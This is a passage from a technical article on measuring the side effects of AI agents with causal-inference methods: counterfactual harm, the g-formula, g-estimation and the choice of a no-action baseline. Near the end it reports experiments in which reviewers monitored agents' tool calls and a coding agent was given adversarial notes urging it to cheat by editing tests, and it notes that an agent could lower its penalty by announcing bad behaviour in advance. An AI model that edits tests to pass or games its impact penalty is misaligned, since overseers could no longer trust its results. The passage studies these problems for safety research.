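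The future-task method that Krakovna and colleagues published in 2020 has this kind of noise. It rewards an agent according to how soon both it and a reference agent, which starts from the baseline state, could finish some later task. The algorithm draws the two agents' chance events separately. Suppose a task takes one step or three, with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9. If both agents had the same luck, the expected reward would be 0.81. With separate luck, at least one of them takes three steps in three cases out of four, and the expected reward falls to 0.77, even if the agent has done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the method creates no incentive to interfere only for deterministic environments, and they leave environments with chance events to future work.

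Attainable utility avoids this problem because its Q-values are averages over what might happen next. The side-effect score in Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife also averages before comparing. Some sampling noise remains, but sampling four times as many states would halve it.

A designer with a simulator can make a same-chance comparison by using the same random numbers in both histories, but each number must be used for the same event in both. If the simulator takes numbers from a single list and the robot's action uses one extra, every later event gets a different number, and the comparison becomes independent without anyone noticing.

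### What data cannot show about single cases

Without a simulator, a designer has to rely on records, and the g-formula recovers only part of what the same-chance comparison needs. Even when all its assumptions hold, it gives the distribution of outcomes under each sequence of actions separately, but not which outcome under one sequence goes with which outcome under another. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Harm* that a randomized trial has the same limit, because no patient is ever in both arms.

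Suppose each vase has a one-half chance of surviving the night, whether or not the robot opens a window. The same vases may survive either way, in which case opening the window changes nothing. Or the draught could break every vase that would have survived and save every vase that would have broken, in which case opening the window changes every outcome. The records would be the same in both cases, and in any case between them.

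The records do set limits, known as the *Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds*. Let p₀ be the probability of a good outcome after the no-op and p₁ the probability after the action. A case of harm needs a good outcome after the no-op and a bad one after the action, so

max(p₀ − p₁, 0) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

For the vases, the share harmed lies between zero and one half. Recorded features can narrow this range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) proves that the tightest bounds come from applying the formula separately to cases with the same features. If half the vases are heavy and survive 90% of the time, and the other half are light and survive 10% of the time, whether or not the window is open, the robot can have harmed at most 10% of them.

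*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) shows that data as good as a trial's determine the expected loss if and only if the loss is *additive*, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one potential outcome. Signed differences are additive, but absolute and truncated differences generally aren't. Taking absolute values or truncating stops gains from cancelling losses, but it also generally makes a same-chance penalty impossible to learn from data alone. Such a penalty can still be learned when the outcome has only two values and the designer knows which way an action can push it. For example, if opening a window can break vases but never save them, the share harmed is p₀ − p₁.

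### Assuming how the histories pair up

A *structural causal model* supplies the missing information by assumption. Each variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise term, and the noise is the only source of chance. To find out what would have happened, an analyst infers the noise from what did happen, changes the action, and reruns the model with the same noise.

Many such models fit the same data. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows this with an example in which an action leads to one of four states.

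| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose the action led to state 2. One model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The number must then have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same number would have led to state 3 after the alternative action. In a second model, which uses the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to state 4. Both models give the probabilities in the table, so no experiment could tell them apart.

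State 3 is an odd answer, because the alternative makes it less likely while leaving state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called *counterfactual stability*, which lets the outcome switch to another state only if the change of action multiplies that state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's. Their *Gumbel-max* model meets this condition. It scores each state by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the state's probability, and the state with the highest score occurs. The random numbers stay the same when the action changes. Under this model, the alternative in the example would have led to state 2 again with a probability of 77% and to state 4 with a probability of 23%.

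For the untouched coin, the Gumbel-max model gives the sensible answer that nothing changes. It gives the same answer when the robot turns the coin over, if the model includes only the probability of heads, which is one half in both histories. To register the change, the model would need to include how the coin landed before the robot touched it. More generally, when an outcome has two possible values, stability implies that an action that lowers a vase's probability of breaking never breaks a vase that would have survived. For a single step of this kind, the Gumbel-max penalty equals the average comparison, so it can't detect harm that the average comparison misses.

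Mistakes in the probabilities also carry over into the pairing. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, with glucose levels and diabetes status hidden. They estimated from their model that about 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy, which was actually worse than the old one. They recommend using the method to pick cases for experts to check. In one such case, the full record showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

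### Counterfactual harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the best-known argument for accepting such assumptions. In its example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived.

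Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)), where U is a person's utility and both outcomes share the same noise. This is a same-chance comparison with a default action, here no treatment, truncated at zero. The next table compares it with the other two estimands, also truncated at zero, where U is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

| Option | Survival | Average | Same-chance | Independent |
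|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the comparison that holds chance events fixed distinguishes the treatments. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 because half of the 20% of patients it kills would have recovered on their own. It also has a larger benefit, 0.4 against 0.3, and Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility from the default. An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments, so Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting λ times the harm from expected utility. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions and outcomes will favor a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment.

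Another of their examples concerns luck that the agent doesn't control. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. If the market is held fixed, she always gains from the trade, so it does no harm. If a designer simulated the market separately with and without the trade, Alice would seem to lose from it in 47% of the pairs.

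Their practical example uses trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They calculate that a lower dose could reduce harm by 90% and the average benefit by 2%. That result depends on the model's assumption that a patient's noise term stays the same at every dose. The trials can't confirm this assumption. Similarly, the survival rates in the first example don't determine the harm, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 for a treatment with 80% survival.

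### Two guns and three treatments

Giving harm extra weight can lead to strange choices. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, consider a player who can swap a gun that kills with probability 1/6 for one that kills with probability 1/7. The two spins are independent, so in 6 cases out of 42 only the old gun would kill the player, and in 5 only the new gun would. If a loss counts twice as much as a gain, the swap is worth 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, and the player should keep the deadlier gun. If the player first averages over each gun's spin and then compares the survival probabilities, the swap is worth 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, and the player should take the safer gun.

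Gelman and Mikhaeil don't conclude that averaging first is always right, because they think it matters whether the chance comes from the treatment, like a spin, or from the person, like a gene. Suppose the choice is between two snakebite antidotes. One fails in people with a genetic condition that occurs in 1/6 of the population, and the other fails in people with a different condition that occurs in 1/7. The probabilities are the same as before, but now switching antidotes kills particular people whom the old one would have saved.

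In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply by applying the roulette numbers to a judge who can demand cash bail. Bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants and causes the rearrest of 12%. A judge who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it might reasonably release everyone. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences are consistent if they are defined over all the potential outcomes, including those that never happen. They also show that, under mild conditions, averaging first removes the special weight on harm that it was supposed to preserve. The roulette example supports this, since doubling the weight on losses can't change which gun has the better odds.

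Sawant and Stensrud find a different problem when there are three options. They rank the results of tuberculosis treatment from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A rule that allows a switch whenever it helps at least as many people as it harms would allow both switches and leave most patients worse off than with no treatment. An impact penalty that compares every option with the same no-op gives each option one number, so its rankings can't form a cycle. Cycles become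 possible again if the no-op means "carry on with the current treatment," because each switch then changes the baseline.

### Chaotic worlds

The same-chance comparison assumes that the agent's actions leave most chance events as they were, which isn't true in a chaotic world. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice, and she wins. In that particular history, the breakfast decided the election. But almost anything else could have decided it too, and Armstrong and Levinstein think the AI's impact should count as low. They propose comparing what one could predict in advance, so the penalty is zero if Alice had an even chance with either breakfast.

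Weather raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a robot's movements stir the air, and weeks later a storm hits one of 100 towns, each equally likely. Without the robot, the storm would almost certainly hit a different town, so a same-chance penalty would count one town struck and another spared against the robot each time it crossed a street. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent facing such penalties will either do nothing or, if the designer lowers the penalty's weight enough to let it move, have too little reason to avoid real damage. Describing the world more coarsely may not help, since the weather is a coarse feature. The average comparison doesn't penalize moving the storm, because each town's risk stays at 1%, but it does penalize an action that makes a second storm likely.

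Comparing probabilities also helps separate accidents from plans. An AI that serves apricots *because* it has worked out that they will elect Alice has raised her chance of winning, by its own estimate, from one half to nearly 1. This works only while the AI can't foresee its accidental effects. If it could predict the result of every breakfast, it would find that any breakfast might decide the election. Lindner and colleagues expect the pressure toward inaction to grow as agents get better at prediction, and they don't want to solve the problem by making agents worse at predicting. A designer could calculate the penalty with a separate, weaker forecasting model, but that model would put Alice's chance at one half whatever the AI served, so the AI could pick the winner without a penalty.

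Averaging hides harm to some people when it is balanced by benefit to others. Calculating a separate average for each person or place reveals some of this harm. If a robot diverts floodwater from one house to another, the expected number of flooded houses stays the same, but each house's risk changes. Separate averages don't help when nobody knows in advance who will suffer, as with treatment 2. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question whether averages miss anything in such cases. They define *interventionist harm* as a worse expected outcome among patients who share the same relevant features, and argue that a doctor who chooses between equally good treatments has met the standard of due care, even if some patients would have done better on the other one.

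That seems right for the storm but less convincing for treatment 2, where the deaths come from a poison known beforehand. A designer who agrees can record the cause of death as a separate outcome. The drug kills a patient with probability 0 in treatment 1 and 0.2 in treatment 2, and an ordinary trial can measure both probabilities without assuming how the histories pair up. The second probability is 0.2 instead of 0.1 because it includes patients who would have died of the disease anyway.

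## Can the no-action outcome be learned from data the agent's own actions produced?

A designer with a perfect simulator can compute the no-action outcome by setting every action to the no-op. Most designers have only logs of what the agent did and what followed. The agent chose those actions in response to its surroundings, so its logs raise the same problems as a doctor's records, where the treatment depends on the patient's condition.

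### An agent that responds to its own effects

Suppose a robot tosses a coin at its first step to decide whether to open a door. The wind is strong on half of all days, but the logs don't record it. If the robot leaves the door shut, a strong wind blows it open one time in five. Whenever the robot finds the door open at its second step, it tosses another coin to decide whether to close it. If the door stays open on a windy day, a vase breaks. A typical set of 2,000 logs would look like this:

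| First action | Door at second step | Second action | Logs | Vases broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | no-op | 500 | 250 |
| open | open | close | 500 | 0 |
| no-op | open | no-op | 50 | 50 |
| no-op | open | close | 50 | 0 |
| no-op | shut | no-op | 900 | 0 |

This is treatment-confounder feedback: the first action changes the door, and the door guides the second action.

The designer wants the blip of opening the door, which is the difference it makes if the robot does nothing afterwards. Opening the door and leaving it open breaks the vase on every windy day, a probability of 0.5. If the robot never acts, the vase breaks only when the wind opens the door, a probability of 0.1. The blip is therefore 0.4, but only one of these four calculations recovers it from the logs:

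| Calculation | Breakage after opening | Breakage after no-op | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the second step | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Keep only logs with a no-op at the second step | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Also compare only logs in which the door was open | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| g-formula | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Without the second step, the estimate for opening the door includes the effects of the robot's later actions. It can therefore understate the effect of opening the door, because the robot's policy often closes it in time. The revenue forecasts that Battocchi and colleagues corrected had the same fault, but they overstated the effect because later investments added to revenue instead of undoing earlier ones.

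Keeping only the logs with a second no-op removes too many windy days from the logs that begin with a no-op. After a first no-op, the robot finds the door open only when the wind is strong, so every log in which it then closes the door comes from a windy day.

Holding the state of the door fixed makes a harmful action look protective. Opening the door endangers the vase only by leaving the door open, so comparing only cases where the door is open removes the whole effect. The remaining difference is collider bias, because if the door is open and the robot didn't open it, the day must be windy.

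Simulations of more complicated cases give similar results. *Beyond Actor-Partner Associations* (2026) simulated pairs of people who each receive treatment twice. Regression that held the intermediate conditions fixed had a mean absolute bias of 0.577, compared with 0.033 for inverse probability weighting and 0.003 for the g-formula.

This kind of error is easy to confuse with the effect of choosing a stepwise baseline, since both can hide a delayed effect. Suppose visitors, rather than the wind, leave the door open on a tenth of days, whatever the weather. A regression that compares only days when the door is open now gives a difference of exactly 0, because the vase breaks half the time whoever opened the door. A stepwise penalty without rollouts also gives 0 for opening the door, because the vase is still whole one step later. The g-formula would correct the regression's estimate to 0.45,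 the true delayed effect, but no change of method would alter the penalty's 0, because it is the correct value of the immediate effect.

### What the state has to include

Reinforcement learning can compute the g-formula through *off-policy* learning, which uses records of one policy to find the value of another, here the policy of doing nothing. That value obeys the same recursion as the stepwise penalty's rollout values, so the learner can start with a guess for every state and correct it each time the log contains a no-op. For two steps without discounting, this amounts to averaging the outcome after a second no-op in each possible state, then averaging those results over the states that follow the first action. The g-formula's weighted sum is the same calculation.

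The two agree only if the state contains everything in the history that helps to predict the outcome. If the learner's state includes the door but not the wind or the first action, the learner pools all 550 logs in which the robot left an open door alone. Vases broke in 300 of them, so it values an open door at 0.545, whether the robot or the wind opened it. The estimated blip is then 0.545 − 0.1 × 0.545, or 0.49 instead of 0.40. Adding either the wind or the first action to the state would correct this, since an open door that the robot didn't open is a sign of wind. The g-formula avoids the error because it conditions on the whole recorded history.

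### When the agent knows more than the log

In the example so far, the robot's choices don't depend on the wind, so sequential exchangeability holds even though nobody recorded the wind. Now suppose the robot can feel the draft. It closes an open door 90% of the time on windy days and 10% on calm ones, but its log still records only the door and its actions.

When the robot has opened the door and then left it open, nine days in ten are calm, so the breakage in the logs is 0.10 instead of 0.50. When the wind has opened the door, every day is windy, and the breakage among doors left open is still 1. The g-formula multiplies that 1 by 0.1, so the estimated effect of opening the door is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. The better the robot is at preventing harm when it senses danger, the safer doing nothing looks in its logs. Collecting more logs of the same kind would make the designer more confident in this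 wrong estimate.

An epidemiologist will find it hard to record all of a doctor's reasons, but an agent's designer can usually log a program's inputs and the probabilities of its actions. If the log contains both, and the agent draws each action at random with those probabilities, sequential exchangeability holds by construction. It can fail if the log keeps only a summary of a camera image, leaves out the agent's memory, or doesn't record why an operator pressed the stop button.

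If the records are incomplete, Vansteelandt and Joffe describe a *sensitivity analysis*. The analyst assumes how strongly actions depend on the unrecorded part of the future outcome, then repeats the estimate over a plausible range of strengths. The analyst can't determine from the data which strength is right. Another option is an *instrument*, a random influence on the actions that affects the outcome only through them. For an agent, this could be a randomly timed request to pause that the agent sometimes ignores. An instrument usually requires stronger assumptions about the form of the effect and gives less precise estimates.

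### Simulators trained on logs

A designer can also train a simulator on the logs and run the no-ops in it. Epidemiologists call this method the *parametric g-formula*. They fit a model for each variable given the past, then use the models to simulate what would happen to people under a treatment plan. To check the models, they usually run the simulation without changing how people were treated and compare the result with the records.

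Lu, Picciotto and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating natural course performance in parametric g-formula*, found that bad models can still match the outcome well. They fitted 20 sets of models to the records of 9,288 car workers exposed to metalworking fluids. Seventeen sets reproduced deaths from cardiovascular disease well, but the sets differed widely on the other variables. One of the worst matched the deaths but was clearly wrong about other things that had happened to the workers. Of 86 published studies they reviewed, 63 compared simulated and observed outcomes in some way, and only 25 checked every variable at every time.

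An agent's simulator could pass the same check because its errors cancel out. If it predicts too many open doors and too little wind, it may still predict the right number of broken vases while the robot behaves as usual. The errors might not cancel out when the simulated robot stops closing doors.

Even carefully chosen models can show effects that don't exist. Robins and Wasserman showed in 1997 that common models of the separate parts of the g-formula generally can't all be right when treatment changes an intermediate condition linked to the outcome but has no effect on the outcome itself, a problem known as the *g-null paradox*.

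Suppose a robot turns a dial that has no effect on a plant but makes a warning light more likely to come on. Poor soil both triggers the light and slows growth, so the light predicts slower growth without causing it. Suppose also that the simulator predicts 10 units less growth when the light is on, and that the probability of the light being on follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve.

| Dial setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
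|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of light | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Predicted loss through the light | 5.0 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| Loss after a straight-line correction for the dial | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

The dial has no effect, so the predicted loss should be the same at every setting. The simulator can predict this only if its separate term for the dial exactly cancels the rise in the second row. A straight-line term can cancel the rise at settings 0 and 3, but it leaves a false effect of 0.8 at the two settings between them.

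More data reduces random error but not the false effect, which makes the problem more obvious without solving it. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) points out that a large enough study will then almost certainly reject the true hypothesis of no effect, even if it randomized every treatment.

More flexible models reduce the error. McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021), in *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, simulated 10,000 people with a treatment that had no effect on an outcome averaging 500. In the longest simulations with a continuous dose, the average estimated effect was 50.4 with the simplest models and −13.5 with the most flexible. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in none of the runs with the simplest models and in 73% of those with the most flexible.

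An absolute penalty would count either of these false effects against the agent. An agent that always takes the no-op would receive no penalty, because its two simulated histories are identical. The error therefore penalizes harmless activity more than inaction, and a designer could mistake the resulting passivity for caution.

### Twenty no-ops in a row

Positivity is also harder to satisfy in practice when the inaction baseline is long. Suppose an agent takes the no-op with probability 0.2 at every step, whatever the state. Inverse probability weighting multiplies each run that matches the baseline by one over the probability of its action sequence.

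| No-ops in a row | Probability | Weight | Matching runs expected in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 3,125 | 320 |
| 10 | 1 in 9.8 million | 9.8 million | 0.1 |
| 20 | about 1 in 10¹⁴ | about 10¹⁴ | 0.00000001 |

After only 20 steps, the fixed inaction baseline needs logs with 20 no-ops in a row (the last row of the table). The stepwise baseline without rollouts needs only one no-op (the first row), which makes it far easier to learn from logs. But if a designer adds 19 further no-ops to catch delayed harm, the stepwise baseline also needs 20 in a row. Its comparisons can start anywhere in a log, so a log of 1,000 steps offers almost 1,000 chances to find a matching run, but this hardly helps when the odds are 1 in 10¹⁴ for each.

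Medical researchers face the same trade-off. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that serious positivity problems remained at five years of follow-up, even after removing patients who were very unlikely to get one of the treatments. Shorter follow-up eased the problem because more patients stayed on one treatment throughout.

The problem may be worse for a trained agent than this example suggests, because the agent may always take the action it considers best, which leaves no runs of inaction to weight. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) gives the medical equivalent, a rule that always starts dialysis when a patient's creatinine is above 3.0.

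Off-policy value learning partly avoids the problem because it doesn't need data from a run of 20 no-ops. It needs only a no-op in each state that such a run would pass through, and these can come from different logs. This works if inaction leads to states the data already covers. But if the agent's job is to water a plant, only 20 no-ops in a row can produce a plant left dry for 20 days. An agent that waters on four days out of five will practically never see that state, so the learner has to guess its value.

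A designer who controls the agent can schedule the missing no-action runs. If the agent stays idle from the start in a randomly chosen 1% of episodes, each of those episodes gets a weight of 100 in estimating the fixed baseline, regardless of episode length. For stepwise rollouts, the designer could switch the agent off for 20 steps at random moments. These pauses are experiments on the real world, so they would be unsafe for an agent that is driving a car.

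### Removing later effects before estimating earlier ones

G-estimation doesn't need runs of no-ops. It works backward through the log, one action at a time. With the original door logs, in which both choices were coin tosses, the steps are:

1. **Estimate the effect of the last action among logs with the same history.** If the robot opened the door, closing it lowers breakage from 0.5 to 0, a blip of −0.5. If the wind opened it, closing it lowers breakage from 1 to 0, a blip of −1.
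2. **Remove that effect from the outcome.** Add 0.5 broken vases to each of the 500 logs in which the robot opened and closed the door, and add 1 to each of the 50 in which it closed a door the wind had opened. The totals become 500 broken vases after opening and 100 after a first no-op, each out of 1,000 logs.
3. **Estimate the effect of the action before it, using the adjusted outcomes.** This gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, the correct blip.

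In a longer log, the designer would remove this effect too and move back another step. Each stage needs variation in only one action, so an agent that takes the no-op with probability 0.2 provides a usable comparison at every step, however long the log is.

This method requires a model of the blips. Here the logs contain many copies of each history, but in a realistic environment almost every history is unique, so the designer has to assume how an action's effect varies with circumstances. Suppose the designer wrongly assumes that closing the door always has the same effect. The estimate for closing becomes −0.55, an average of −0.5 and −1 weighted toward the more common case. Removing that amount from every log in which the robot closed the door then gives a blip of about 0.45 for opening it, so the error in the later action's estimate carries over to the earlier one's.

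Lewis and Syrgkanis adapted the procedure to machine learning. For each action, one model predicts the outcome from the history and another predicts the action from the history. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value and regresses the outcome's residual on the action's residual. The history doesn't explain the action's residual, so under sequential exchangeability it can be treated as random. Any machine learning method can make the predictions, as long as the analyst trains it on different logs from the ones it is applied to.

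Small errors in these two predictions have little effect on the estimated blips. In the version that Vansteelandt and Joffe describe, only one of the two has to be right, as long as the model of the blips is also right. A designer who logged the agent's action probabilities already knows one of the two exactly.

Lewis and Syrgkanis show that the error may still grow exponentially with the number of steps if a random choice at one step stays strongly correlated with all the agent's later actions. If the correlation fades, the error grows only polynomially. An agent that tosses a coin once and then commits to one of two long plans is therefore much harder to learn from than one that keeps making small random choices.

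### What poor overlap does to the answer

G-estimation works better than weighting when the agent almost never idles in some situations, because it gives those situations little influence. Suppose the agent takes the no-op with probability 0.5 in half of all situations and 0.01 in the other half. The weighted estimate then has nearly seven times the variance of the g-estimate, according to Vansteelandt and Joffe's formulas for a single treatment with a constant effect.

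Simulations in *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) support this. The paper tested a single treatment and steadily reduced the overlap between treated and untreated people, until the largest weights rose from about 15 to 105. The typical error rose from 0.12 to 0.46 for an estimator that used weights, but only from 0.10 to 0.14 for regression on leftovers, as in the method above. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) applies a similar idea to sequences of treatments by giving less weight to those that rarely occur.

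This stability has a drawback for measuring side effects. If the effect varies between situations, the g-estimate in the example takes about 96% of its weight from those in which the agent often idles. The estimate can therefore be precise but barely reflect the other situations, where the agent may avoid the no-op because inaction is dangerous.

### Learning all the blips at once

Lewis and Syrgkanis's method estimates the effects of actions one at a time, so with neural networks it would need a separate network for each step. DeepBlip, a neural network by Ma and colleagues, learns all of these effects, called blips, together. One part predicts treatments and outcomes from a patient's history, and another predicts the blips.

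The target for each blip depends on the later blips, which the network hasn't learned yet. So at each round of training, the network produces two copies of its current predictions. The method uses one copy, taken as correct, to remove the later effects, then adjusts the other to fit what remains. Ma and colleagues report that DeepBlip outperformed earlier methods on clinical datasets.

For an impact penalty, the form of DeepBlip's blips matters more than the model's accuracy. DeepBlip multiplies each future treatment by a coefficient that depends on the history before the planned sequence starts, but not on what happens during the sequence. Doctors can therefore add up its predictions, but the model can't give a second blow to a vase an effect of zero only when the first blow has landed. Making new predictions after every step would help, because the history would then include the broken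 vase, but a penalty computed for a plan in advance could still count the damage twice.

### Randomizing what happens to an agent

Sawarni and colleagues' study of tool-call reviews applied g-estimation to language-model agents. Its treatments are things experimenters do *to* an agent, and its outcomes are whether the agent completes its task or breaks a rule. "No treatment" means letting the agent go ahead without a review, which is nearly the opposite of a no-op. The study therefore doesn't measure the agents' side effects on the world, although its design could be used to measure them.

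Every intervention was randomized by coin toss, so sequential exchangeability holds regardless of how the agent works internally. One benchmark simulated customer service for a shop, and another simulated a phone. In both, a stronger model (GPT-6 Luna) reviewed the tool calls of GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. In a third benchmark, Qwen3.5 Flash worked on coding problems, some with contradictory tests. After each of its first five failed attempts, it received either a neutral note or an adversarial one that encouraged it to cheat by editing the tests.

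| Intervention | Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review any time or calculation call | phone task score | +1.8 points | −0.2 to 3.8 |
| Review only calls that build a timestamp | phone task score | +6.9 points | 1.2 to 12.6 |
| Adversarial note after first failed attempt | rule violation | +3.3 percentage points | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| Adversarial note after fifth failed attempt | rule violation | +9.4 percentage points | 2.9 to 15.9 |
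| Adversarial note with under 50% of tests passing | rule violation | +0.3 percentage points | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| Adversarial note with at least 80% but not all passing | rule violation | +5.7 percentage points | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The phone figures for GPT-5 nano assume that coin tosses still decide the later reviews. Sawarni and colleagues needed no model of the blips for these figures because they knew the probability of every review. They used g-estimation to find the effect of a review with no reviews after it. An agent that makes 20 calls avoids review on all of them only about once in a million runs, so waiting for unreviewed logs would be impractical.

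They also tested g-estimation against direct experiments. In the shop benchmark, they used 2,280 randomized runs to predict the benefit of nine review policies, such as reviewing every request for order details. They then ran each policy 456 times to measure its benefit directly. Both methods found a benefit for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell within g-estimation's 95% interval for eight of them. This is encouraging evidence that the method works for agents, but the blip models relied on features chosen by hand, such as whether an earlier call had failed, and the agents were small models doing short tasks.

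Experimenters could use this design to measure side effects by randomly blocking an agent's proposed tool calls and later comparing the state of the office or shop. The treatment would be the agent's own action, and a blocked call would be the no-op. A blocked agent would probably try again, so a simple comparison would understate the harm, as the own-policy comparison did with the off-switch. G-estimation could remove the effects of the later calls and recover the blip, which is the effect of one call followed only by no-ops, if the experimenters also randomized those later calls and modeled their effects correctly.

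## Is doing nothing the right thing to compare with?

Blocking a tool call is a reasonable no-op in an office, because the office stays much the same while the agent waits. But if an agent driving a car on a winding road takes a no-op, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent compared with this baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

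### When a no-op does harm

Suppose the car is at its last bend, and that wrecking it and spilling the coffee each count as a loss of 1. Letting go of the wheel causes both losses. The table compares each of the agent's options with a no-op and with following the road carefully.

| What the agent does | No-op, signed | No-op, truncated | No-op, absolute | Following the road, any difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
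| Steers and keeps the coffee upright | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Steers and spills the coffee | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lets go of the wheel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With a no-op as the baseline, a truncated penalty is the same for all three options. An absolute penalty is worse, because it is highest for careful driving and half as high for spilling the coffee. Only signed differences rank the options correctly.

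If the penalty is a signed difference, replacing the no-op with another default changes the penalty for every option by the same amount, because the agent can't change the baseline outcome. The agent's choice therefore stays the same. This is also true of whole plans under the fixed inaction baseline, provided the agent can't change how long the penalty applies. The choice of default matters mainly for truncated and absolute differences.

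Under the fixed inaction baseline, the car doesn't crash if it starts parked. But Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, so never acting also ends in a crash. They think a baseline should represent a safe policy, whereas Krakovna and colleagues only require it to represent what happens by default. Using the default works well for the sushi but badly for the car, because a truncated penalty doesn't count damage that the crash would also have caused.

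### What counts as doing nothing

In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that doing nothing is usually well defined in toy environments but not in the real world. For a car, doing nothing could mean letting go of the wheel, holding it at its current angle, cutting the motor or handing control to a passenger, and each leads to a different outcome.

Epidemiologists would call this a failure of consistency, because "no-op" can mean several different things. Until the designer chooses one, Y(0) has no single value for a simulator to estimate.

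Even a precisely defined no-op can be a poor baseline when other people expect the agent to act. Drivers behind a car rely on it to keep moving. If the baseline is a driver who suddenly stops driving, every ordinary driver has an enormous effect on traffic, because continuing to drive prevents a pile-up at every moment. If the baseline is a car that never left the garage, the same driver only makes the road slightly more crowded. Neither comparison identifies what most people would call bad driving.

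### Comparing with another policy

A designer can replace the no-op with any reference policy ρ, such as following the road. The blip of an action then measures how the outcome changes if the agent takes that action before following ρ, instead of following ρ from that step on. Each comparison still starts where the previous one ended, so the signed blips add up to the effect of the agent's whole plan compared with ρ.

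This removes the excess penalty for careful steering on the road with ten bends. If ρ steers, no rollout contains a crash, so the truncated and absolute penalties are both 0. The difficulty is finding ρ. Krakovna and colleagues suggested a policy of following the road but noted that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues add that building a safe policy from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always possible.

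The baseline could instead be what a person would do. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Kosoy proposed in 2021 to compare an agent with one that always delegates to a human. That proposal concerned how well an agent performs, whereas impact penalties use baselines to measure how much an agent changes the world. The two are harder to separate when the reference policy is competent, because doing worse than the policy then counts as causing harm. If a human would have driven perfectly, an agent that scrapes a parked car has caused harm relative to that baseline, even if the car it was driving would have crashed without a driver.

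Another option is to compare the agent's behavior with what people expected it to do. In the example of the hospital agent that ignores alarms after the nurses have stopped their rounds, this comparison counts the harm to every patient whose alarm it ignores, whereas a comparison with no-ops gives an effect of zero. However, people may disagree about what they expect, and an agent could lower its penalty by announcing in advance that it will behave badly.

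Fixing the reference beforehand would prevent this. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2026 proposal to price the risks of agents' actions, specifies the safe default for each action and history in a contract. The operator therefore can't choose the default that gives the lowest price after seeing the prices.

Li and colleagues need no special inactive option, because their harm rate can compare any two actions. The designer must still choose which two.

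### Shifting actions instead of removing them

Epidemiologists face a similar problem with exposures that nobody can remove, such as air pollution. A *modified treatment policy* changes the exposure that would have occurred by a set amount, such as a 10% cut. Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2020) extend the method to repeated treatments in *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies*. They argue that such interventions are more meaningful in practice than setting everyone's exposure to one value, and that researchers can design them to satisfy positivity.

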